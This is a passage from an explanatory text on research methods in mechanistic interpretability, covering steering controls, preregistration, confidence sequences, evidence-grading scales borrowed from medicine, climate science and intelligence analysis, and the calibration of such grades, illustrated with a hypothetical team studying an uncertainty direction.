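Directions built for other purposes are useful controls alongside random ones. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a task direction had a normalized effect of 0.54 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.18 for a random direction. Three other structured directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so beating the random direction did not show that the effect was specific to the task direction. In a Llama model, the task direction scored 0.82 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.09. The uncertainty team should therefore include directions for hedging words and answer length among its controls.

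Testing a steered model on unrelated tasks shows whether steering simply damages it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, selected a layer and strength for seven behaviours in four models, then froze these settings and tested them on new data, without searching again if they failed. To pass, the settings had to preserve both the behavioural effect and accuracy on three general benchmarks. When Raj allowed a loss of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings passed, and at three points 72.7% did. Some interventions that met the limits still damaged abilities outside those benchmarks. The hypothetical team should therefore include tasks unrelated to uncertainty, such as simple arithmetic, and check that the model can still choose the right letter when the answer is obvious.

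### New prompts and new models

A feature may work only in the format used to find it. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 internal features in Qwen3-4B that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards words such as "might". Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers, while random features had no effect. This is weak evidence that the features represent uncertainty, because they were selected partly for their effect on those words. Testing them in other formats was more informative. When the model could reply "I don't know", strengthening them changed 30 of 82 overconfident answers into refusals. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings changed, perhaps because the model already assigned about 95% probability to a rating of 5.

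A claim that fails to transfer to new data can be narrowed without being refuted. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) preregistered a set of interventions on a language model and repeated 102 of its test conditions on a second text collection. A finding about newline tokens did not transfer, so the study limited that claim to the original dataset.

For other models, the team can recompute the direction or carry it over with a linear map fitted on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker tried the linear map for truthfulness and sentiment. Carried-over probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance, while carried-over steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance, and they describe the difference only as a tendency. If the team recomputes the direction from its original correctness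 data, agreement between models would be weak evidence, because each model would receive the same confounded examples.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, treats whole models as the fresh data. The framework, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has three stages called Predict, Intervene and Validate:

- Predict: derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it and test it blind on new models.
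- Intervene: alter the mechanism, with controls for confounds and a range of intervention strengths.
- Validate: test the claim under unfamiliar conditions without changing any settings.

Bugaud applied this procedure to a mechanism in simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The blind prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their registered thresholds, which is good evidence that the first stage can reject ideas. Nobody can train 300 large language models for one test, so the hypothetical team would have to use new prompts and a few existing models. Its conclusion would then apply only to those models.

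### Preregistration in practice

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, method and decision rule before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for behavioural experiments on AI systems, and most of its fields suit interpretability too. Researchers record the exact model version, sampling settings and prompts, the rules for excluding responses, and the statistical test. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. If a later stage depends on an earlier result, they write that decision rule in advance.

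The uncertainty team's registration could be short: "We found this direction while studying correctness and noticed the hedged answers afterwards. We will score 168 new answers, 42 per cell, using the frozen direction at the same layer and token. We predict that certain answers will outscore uncertain ones and that wording will change scores by less than 0.5 standard deviations. If the 95% interval for the uncertainty effect lies below 0.5 standard deviations, that will count against our claim. We will exclude questions with refusals and report every cell."

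Public registries such as OSF provide an independent record of when predictions were made. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) used a simpler method. It saved predictions in a file with a timestamp and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper describes these as local records, not a third-party registry, so readers have to trust whoever keeps them.

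Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows what preregistration looks like across a whole project. The paper asks whether language models calculate intermediate values that they never write down. Much of the work concerns Ouro-1.4B, a model that can run its layers up to four times before answering. An appendix lists the status and result of every analysis, using these main labels:

- Preregistered: Merin froze the thresholds and verdicts before the run.
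- Rule before running: the idea came after other results, but Merin wrote down how to interpret the outcome before seeing it.
- Exploratory: the code contained a decision rule before the data came in, but there was no frozen registration.
- Pilot: the run helped to choose a later design and had no decision rule.

A few entries also say "post hoc, no rule". The following examples show how the labels work.

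| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on math word problems, four loops against one | Preregistered | Passed: +16.5 points |
| The same gain on altered versions of the problems | Preregistered | Unclear: +6.4 points against a bar of 8.25 |
| Probe for an intermediate value at the last prompt token | Preregistered | Unscorable |
| Standard probe without data compression | Rule before running | Accuracy still only 0.16–0.24 |
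| Detecting a copied digit with prompts that differ in one token | Exploratory | Digit present |
| Finding where a model uses an unwritten country name | Pilot | Chose positions for a registered test |

Passing the test does not show that Ouro calculates in hidden steps, because almost all of the gain came from the second loop, which also improved performance on tasks without arithmetic.

The most instructive result is the one that could not be scored, because this kind of probe failed a sanity check included in the plan. The probe had to read a digit that appeared in the question, and it scored 40.8%, exactly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common digit. A failure to find the intermediate value would therefore not have been evidence that the value was absent. Merin later used closely matched prompts to show that copied digits were present at that position.

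A similar check exposed a fault in Merin's first method for deciding whether a value followed the arithmetic operation. The method failed on a case where the model was about to write the value. Merin replaced it, froze the new version, and confirmed that it passed two fresh checks before using it on the open questions. The uncertainty team could add such a positive control by including questions whose answers the model can only guess, such as the result of a future coin toss.

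One preregistered study of intermediate values scored 0.118, below its bar of 0.15. Merin then set a bar of 0.025 for the next study, and its word problems passed. Both studies were preregistered, but the second provides weaker support because Merin already knew roughly what score to expect. The appendix states that Merin set the second bar after the first result.

### Looking at results as they arrive

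Researchers often check results during a run and stop once the pattern looks convincing. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. If a team tests its data at five equally spaced points, using the 5% threshold each time, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a solution from statistics to interpretability. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with the guarantee that

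P(the true value is inside the interval at every sample size) ≥ 95%

The researcher can therefore look as often as she likes and stop whenever she wants. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n observations receives

δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²)

and these shares add up to 0.05. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval then extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) either side of the average. After 128 observations that is 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the corresponding interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

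More efficient versions need fewer prompts when scores vary little. Asiaee tested whether restoring a 13-component circuit in GPT-2 small recovered at least 90% of a behaviour on average. The simple sequence needed 1,875 prompts to establish that it did, and the efficient one needed 102.

The uncertainty team could use such a sequence for the steering test, where the model either passes or answers and each score is 0 or 1. For the crossed design, fixing the sample at 168 answers and waiting for all of them is easier. Asiaee stresses that the method addresses estimation, not identification, so the team could use it to measure precisely how often steering makes the model pass but would still have to work out why.

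### Does preregistration slow exploration?

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because a researcher can quietly try many versions and report the one that worked. She is answering researchers who consider a plan pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. To illustrate the risk, she tested whether language models show anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the measured effect ranged from the reverse of anchoring to well above the usual human range, so a researcher could have picked combinations to support almost any conclusion.

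The objection is stronger for early exploration, when nobody yet knows what to test. The invented team could not have registered a hypothesis about hedging before it noticed the hedged answers, and a rule requiring one might have discouraged it from reading them. But the team can explore freely, label the result exploratory and preregister only the follow-up. It can also report unplanned findings from the follow-up if it labels them exploratory too.

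Researchers can also cheat by running the experiment first and registering it afterwards. In Vaccaro's template, they disclose their pilot studies and confirm that data collection has not begun, which makes deception riskier but can't prevent it.

A more serious limitation is that a plan can commit a team to a bad test. If someone had preregistered the usual comparison of benchmark questions with casual chat messages, a probe that tracked only format would have passed. A subtler case comes from Merin's project, where one registered test replaced activations between an equation and the model's answer with activations from a partner problem. Only 0.2–0.3% of answers changed as they would have if the model had been carrying the intermediate value forward by itself. But both problems in each pair had the same final answer, so the test could not detect a model that was already carrying the answer.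 After a review of the draft identified this flaw, Merin registered a new test using pairs with different answers. About 8% of the answers changed to the partner's, which counted as unclear under the rules.

Reviewers can catch such flaws earlier if they see the plan before the data exist, as they do in journals that accept "registered reports". For the uncertainty experiment, a good reviewer would probably ask about obscure subjects, and the team could add the matched stories before scoring any answers.

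## Grading scales, and how to label a claim

Until the uncertainty team runs its experiment, readers of its project note can't quickly tell whether each of the three claims is a measurement or a guess. Medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis have the same problem with higher stakes, and each has an official scale for rating how well evidence supports a finding, while interpretability so far has only proposals. The older scales are a good place to start because people know their flaws from years of use.

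### GRADE in medicine

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the system began as an informal collaboration in 2000, and more than 120 organisations now endorse or use it.

The design of the studies sets the starting level. Under the rules in Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from most other studies starts at low. Reviewers then subtract one level for a serious concern, or two for a very serious one, in any of five areas:

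- risk of bias: flaws in the design or conduct of the studies
- inconsistency: studies that disagree for no known reason
- indirectness: studies that measured something other than what the reader wants to know
- imprecision: a confidence interval too wide to settle the question
- publication bias: studies with unwelcome results that are probably missing

Several minor concerns can together lower the rating by one level. The rating for evidence from non-randomised studies can rise if the effect is large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect instead of producing it.

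Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical studies, prints these grades in summary tables. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) includes an example covering nine trials of compression stockings on long flights.

| Outcome | Effect of stockings | People (trials) | Certainty | Reason for lowering it |
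|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-vein clots without symptoms, low-risk passengers | From 10 per 1,000 to 1 | 2,637 (9) | High | None |
| Clots in surface veins | From 13 per 1,000 to 6 | 1,804 (8) | Moderate | The interval includes no effect |
| Swelling, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.7 points lower | 1,246 (6) | Low | Unvalidated measure, no blinding |

All three grades come from the same group of trials, so a grade applies to a claim, not to a study. The swelling result has a narrow confidence interval, from 4.5 to 4.9 points, but it has the lowest grade because the trials measured swelling badly. Similarly, the invented team has thousands of answers and precise average scores, but it never measured uncertainty.

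GRADE's starting grades transfer easily to interpretability. Randomised trials start with a high grade because randomisation breaks the link between a treatment and the patients' other characteristics. A crossed design does something similar for the properties of a prompt, so its results can also start high, whereas a pattern noticed in a dataset built for another purpose should start low. GRADE's rule of raising the grade when larger doses have larger effects transfers badly. If stronger steering produces more hedging, the direction could equally well represent uncertainty or a cautious style, so the result is no reason to raise the grade of either interpretation.

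The meaning of a grade also depends on its use. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* defines certainty in a guideline as confidence that the estimate is good enough to support a recommendation, and in a review of evidence as confidence that the estimate is close to the truth. Similarly, an engineer who wants to flag unreliable answers could reasonably accept evidence that would not satisfy a researcher studying how models represent uncertainty.

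### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, grades findings on two scales, confidence and likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines confidence by the quality and quantity of the evidence and by how well it agrees. Report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The likelihood scale uses probabilities.

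The distinction matters because two estimates can have the same probability and very different support. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and counted about 5,000 heads gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and so does someone who has never seen the coin. Ten heads in a row should hardly change the first person's estimate but might change the second person's a lot. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. Authors should give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. They must also include a "traceable account", a description in the text of the evidence and reasoning behind each rating.

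US intelligence agencies make the same distinction. Their directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), also defines probability words, but defines them differently.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
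| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" in one vocabulary and "about as likely as not" in another, so an interpretability researcher who has a probability in mind should state the number.

Under ICD 203, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. They must also assess plausible alternatives and name developments that would change their judgement. Interpretability researchers could adopt all of these rules without adopting the ICD 203 scale.

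The rule that separates confidence from likelihood has been hard to follow. NIU (2024), a 2019 National Intelligence University paper that the government released in 2024, attributes this to the directive's failure to define confidence levels. Agencies agreed on the words "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on the criteria. The paper also points out that the two scales depend on many of the same factors. Its example is an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that she has low confidence in this judgement. The two statements make no sense together, because poor evidence cannot justify near certainty.

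Interpretability researchers can reduce the overlap by using a confidence grade for the evidence collected so far and a probability for the result of the next experiment. In the earlier worked example, it can be true both that the team's interpretation had very little support and that the one-word test had a 25% chance of producing the predicted result.

### The Mechanistic Validity tiers

Mechanistic Validity (2026) is a website that adapts ideas of this kind to claims that a particular component of a network performs a particular computation. Its main pages name no author, so readers should treat it as one proposal and not as a standard the field has agreed on. It asks five questions about a claim:

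- Construct validity: is the thing named in the claim a coherent concept?
- Measurement validity: are the measurements reliable?
- Internal validity: does the evidence establish that the component does the job?
- External validity: does the result hold under other conditions?
- Interpretive validity: does the explanation go beyond the evidence?

The answers place the claim in one of five tiers. The table lists the main requirements for each tier, taken from Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*. Each tier also requires everything listed above it.

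| Tier | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined entity, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the component changes the behaviour more than disrupting a random one of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is enough to reproduce the behaviour, other behaviours change much less, and the result repeats across prompts, ablation methods or random seeds |
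| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears in new sets of prompts or another size of model |
| Validated (within scope) | The function of every part is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and tests confirm where the explanation stops working |

Two further verdicts are not part of this sequence. A claim is "disconfirmed" if a specific prediction fails or if the result turns out to be an artefact of the method. It is "underdetermined" if the evidence is about equally probable under several explanations. The uncertainty reading is underdetermined, because the rival explanations already named predict the cluster of hedged answers equally well.

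The weakest of the five kinds of validity limits the tier. A claim with excellent causal evidence but unreliable measurements stays at "proposed". Mechanistic Validity applies similar reasoning to the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, the task that Mahale used. The circuit reproduced 87% of the behaviour when researchers replaced the rest of the model's activations with averages. Miller and colleagues found that the figure fell below 50% under a different ablation method. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* leave the circuit at "causally suggestive" because of this drop and because nobody had tested whether the circuit's effect was specific.

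The pages of the site do not agree with one another.

| Subject | *Verdicts* page | Elsewhere on the site |
|---|---|---|
| The tier just below "validated" | Triangulated | Mechanistically supported |
| Published work that counts as validated | Includes a small network for modular addition | None |
| Circuit for comparing years ("Greater-Than") | Mechanistically supported | Causally suggestive |
| Circuit for completing Python documentation | Underdetermined | Causally suggestive |
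| Circuit for gender bias | An example of disconfirmation | Proposed |

The first two disagreements are with Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, and the other three are with the case studies. The *Verdicts* page is the better guide to the order of the tiers. Its detailed requirements for "triangulated" include everything required for "mechanistically supported", and Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* uses the same order.

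The dispute about "validated" is harder to resolve. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights of a one-layer network how it performs this task. Mechanistic Validity's *Grokking / Modular Addition* rates their explanation as validated and describes every criterion as satisfied, but it also rates the evidence from other architectures as weak. The explanation also passes the specificity test by default, because the network has only one task and an ablation has no other behaviour to damage. "Validated" is defensible if it means that researchers have explained this one network, but it would be misleading as a forecast of how well the method works on a language model.

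The format of the site's verdicts is more useful than its ladder of tiers. A full verdict states the claim's scope, the strongest and weakest evidence, and what the claim would need to reach the next tier. A partial verdict must list the kinds of validity that nobody has addressed. This makes it harder for later papers to cite the claim as if it had passed every test.

### Tracing what a claim depends on

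A grade can become outdated even if the claim itself doesn't change. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that they could not be compared because their methods differed. Anyone who had relied on either study would have learned this only by chance.

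Lan and colleagues propose a system that links each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on, down to the individual plot. If somebody refutes an assumption, the system marks every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alerts the people following those claims. AI agents would trace the links, and people would check them. The system would be part of a public platform that also accepts replications, negative results and unfinished work, much of which now gets lost in chat servers and social media threads. The platform has no users yet, and the paper presents it as an experiment.

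The uncertainty example shows what such links would add. Suppose someone discovers that the team's marking program counted "possibly Lisbon" as incorrect even when the answer was Lisbon. The three claims would be affected differently:

- The first claim would need new wording, because the direction separates answers the program accepted from answers it rejected.
- The second claim would survive, because the team didn't use the marks when it counted hedges in the steered answers.
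- The third claim would lose its only evidence, because the marking error alone would have put hedged answers at the low end.

A reader who knew only that "the data had an error" might have discarded all three.

Dependencies also reveal a weakness in the weakest-link rule. If a claim requires several independent assumptions to be true, its probability cannot exceed the product of theirs:

P(claim) ≤ P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ)

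If a claim depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, confidence in the claim can be at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A rule based only on the weakest assumption would set the limit at 90%. Assumptions are often correlated, which puts the limit somewhere between these figures. GRADE handles this problem better than such a rule because several minor concerns can together lower the rating, even if none would alone.

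Lan and colleagues suggest automating such calculations with probabilistic logic, in which rules with adjustable weights connect evidence to hypotheses. They want people to verify the results, which seems wise because a computer can multiply probabilities correctly even if they are all guesses.

### A label for interpretability claims

A researcher can combine these ideas in a short label with eight entries: the claim, its grade, its scope, the strongest evidence, whether the hypothesis came before the data, whether someone built the dataset for this distinction, the open rivals and the next experiment. The grade needs a definition that refers to tests, because undefined words caused much of the trouble with ICD 203. Four levels are enough:

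- Very low: the claim fits results already in hand, but so does at least one serious rival.
- Low: indirect evidence, such as a similar result in other models, also supports the claim, but nobody has tested it directly.
- Moderate: the claim has passed a direct test on fresh data that its main rival would probably have failed.
- High: the claim has passed several such tests, using methods with different assumptions, across the whole of its stated scope, and no serious rival remains open.

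The GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions of its system, so a researcher who uses these definitions should not call the result a GRADE rating. A claim that fails a direct test should keep its label and be graded "refuted", so that other researchers don't propose it again.

The table applies the label to the uncertainty example.

| Entry | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|
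| Claim | The direction separates correct from incorrect answers to new questions | Steering along the direction changes how often the model hedges | The direction tracks the model's uncertainty |
| Grade | Low | Moderate | Very low |
| Scope | One model and layer, factual questions | The same model and layer, one range of steering strengths | The same model and layer, factual questions |
| Strongest evidence | Separation on the original questions, and similar results in other models | Opposite pushes changed hedging in opposite directions on further questions | Hedged answers cluster at the low end |
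| Hypothesis before data? | Yes | Yes, for the steering data | No |
| Dataset built for this distinction? | Yes | Yes, the team varied the steering itself | No, it was built for correctness |
| Open rivals | Overfitting | None for the claim as worded | Cautious style, answer length, correctness, obscure subjects |
| Next experiment | Score held-out questions | Compare with several hundred random directions and measure other changes | Cross certainty with hedged wording in 168 new answers |

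The first claim needed rewording before it could have a useful grade. Because the direction v is itself the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, the difference between their average scores on the original questions is

v · (mean for correct − mean for incorrect) = v · v

This is the squared length of v, which is positive unless the two averages are identical. The claim "Correct answers score higher on average in our data" was therefore almost certain to be true, and readers would learn nothing from a high grade for it. The claim that the direction works on new questions could be false, so it is worth grading. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a direction that worked on new trivia questions in six other models, but they used activations from before the answer began. This indirect evidence raises the grade from very low to low. Testing the direction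 on held-out questions would take an afternoon and could raise the grade to moderate.

The second claim has the highest grade of the three, even though it is about cause and effect and the first is only about correlation. The team changed the activations directly and saw the result on questions it had not used before. The main rival explanation, that hedging varies from run to run, would not explain why opposite pushes had opposite effects. The claim is also modest, since it would remain true, though much less interesting, if most random directions had the same effect. A stronger claim, that this direction has a special role in hedging, would get a very low grade and stay at "proposed" under the Mechanistic Validity tiers until the team compares the direction with random ones.

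For the third claim, the two "no" entries are more informative than the grade because they show that the team noticed the pattern before making the claim and that nobody balanced the data to separate uncertainty from hedging. If the crossed experiment shows an effect of certainty but not of wording, the grade should rise to moderate. It should not yet rise to high, because obscure subjects would remain a possible explanation until the team runs the matched stories.

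In an abstract or a message to a colleague, most of the label fits in one sentence, such as "We suspect that this direction tracks the model's uncertainty (very low confidence, because we noticed the pattern after the fact in data built to study correctness, and a cautious writing style would explain it equally well)." When the grade changes, the team should add the date and the reason and keep the old grade visible. ICD 203 similarly requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from their earlier ones.

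### Whether grades are accurate

A labeling system could be clear and popular but still assign the wrong grades. The usual test for this is calibration. A grader is calibrated if, of the claims she considers 90% likely to hold, about 90% hold, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, she has to attach a probability to each grade, which neither GRADE nor the IPCC's confidence scale does.

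Suppose a laboratory grades 100 claims and then tests all of them.

| Grade | Probability the laboratory had in mind | Claims | Held up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Moderate | 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Low | 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Very low | 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The lower three grades are calibrated, but the laboratory is overconfident when it assigns a high grade. If the true success rate for high grades were 90%, a result as low as 14 out of 20 would occur only about 1% of the time. The laboratory should either require more evidence for a high grade or tell readers that a high grade means 70%.

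Calibration alone doesn't make grades useful. Altogether, 43 of the 100 claims held up, so a grader who assigned a probability of 43% to every claim would be perfectly calibrated and would help nobody choose between them. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, penalises this. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim held up and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The laboratory scores 0.203 despite its overconfidence. The grader who always gives 43% scores 0.245, and one who calls everything "moderate" at 60% scores 0.274.

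Real records of this kind would have two flaws. Researchers probably choose to test the claims they already believe. A claim can also hold up because the follow-up test has the same confound as the original data. For example, a new set of multiple-choice questions would have had the same confound for the probe that detected benchmark format. Researchers therefore need to check grades on models where the answer is already known.

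One way to test a grading scale is to plant known behaviours in models. An engineer could train one copy of a model to hedge when its answers to a question vary, and another to hedge whenever the question is about geography. If geography questions are also the hardest, hedged answers from both copies might fall at the low end of a correctness direction. Graders who don't know which copy they have would see the sorted answers, grade the claim that the hedging reflects uncertainty, and revise the grade as they receive further experimental results. Some copies should have nothing planted in them, so that the organisers can count false discoveries. Estimating the success rate of a grade to within 10 percentage points would take about 35 claims if the true rate is 90%, and about 92 if it is 60%.

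Planting a behaviour in a model gives graders a known answer only for claims about what the model does. An engineer who trains a model to hedge knows when it should hedge, but not how its layers produce the hedging. Testing claims about mechanisms requires models whose computation is known. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests circuit-finding methods on partly artificial models of this kind, and on ordinary language models for which earlier researchers have published a circuit. The artificial models provide more reliable answers, because a published circuit may be incomplete or depend on the ablation method, as the one for indirect object identification does. But they may also be easier to analyse than models trained on ordinary text, in which case graders calibrated on them would be overconfident about other models.

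Knowing the right answer can greatly change a grade. Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. The autoencoders might have earned a respectable rating for how well they reproduced the activations, but most types missed nearly all of the true features. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that the pass marks in their own framework for evaluating interpretability methods may have no theoretical basis and will need empirical calibration.

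Until such tests are common, a researcher can start from a base rate. In Bugaud's work on small recurrent networks, only 2 of 15 hypotheses met their registered thresholds. Missing a threshold doesn't prove a hypothesis false, but a team that expects most of its untested hypotheses to pass should have a reason to think it will do better.

### False rigour, blanket hedging and inconsistent grading

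A grade is a judgement, but in print it can look like a measurement. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to cover only minimum requirements. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rule out a single numerical score because two claims with the same score can have quite different gaps. A named tier also hides those gaps. The site's pages put the Greater-Than circuit in two different tiers, and a reader who saw only one of them would not know that the rating was debatable.

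The best protection is to print the reasons next to the grade, as Cochrane does. A reader who thinks blinding hardly matters for swollen ankles can then disagree with that downgrade and adjust the rating. However, a label can't list rival explanations that nobody has thought of, and an empty entry for open rivals may mean that the team did not look very hard.

People may also protect themselves by hedging everything. NIU describes an apparent default to "moderate" in intelligence products, which suggests that this happens. "Moderate" is attractive when it means only "somewhere in the middle". If it requires a direct test on fresh data, a cautious author cannot choose it without having run one. She could still label everything "very low", but a calibration record would show that she was too cautious if half of those claims later held up. Both older systems also discourage needless caution.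 Under ODNI's rules, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, and the IPCC's guidance lets authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. However, the IPCC also reserves findings with low or very low confidence for areas of major concern. That rule would harm exploratory work, because an interpretability team that followed it could hardly share an early idea.

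The best-supported objection is that different people will grade the same claim differently. According to *Confident, likely, or both?*, critics found that report authors applied the IPCC's language inconsistently in its Fifth Assessment Report, and the distinctions between the IPCC's scales remain unclear. A 2020 study on the GRADE Working Group's own reading list found that guideline developers in the United States applied the criteria for using GRADE inconsistently. Grading seems no easier in interpretability. For *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two people rated AI agents' explanations of circuits. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent had identified the task (κ = 0.96), but much less on whether a proposed experiment fully tested the hypothesis (κ = 0.46). The second judgement is close to the one that separates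 a low grade from a moderate one.

The study resolved the disagreement by using the lower of the two scores. That makes the ratings stricter, but it also lets the harsher rater decide every disagreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest a better approach, in which each member writes down a rating before the discussion begins, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The team can then publish the individual ratings along with the final one. If one member grades the uncertainty reading "low" and another grades it "very low", the label should include both grades and the reason for the difference. Perhaps only the second member thinks a cautious writing style is a serious rival explanation, and the crossed experiment would show which of them is right.
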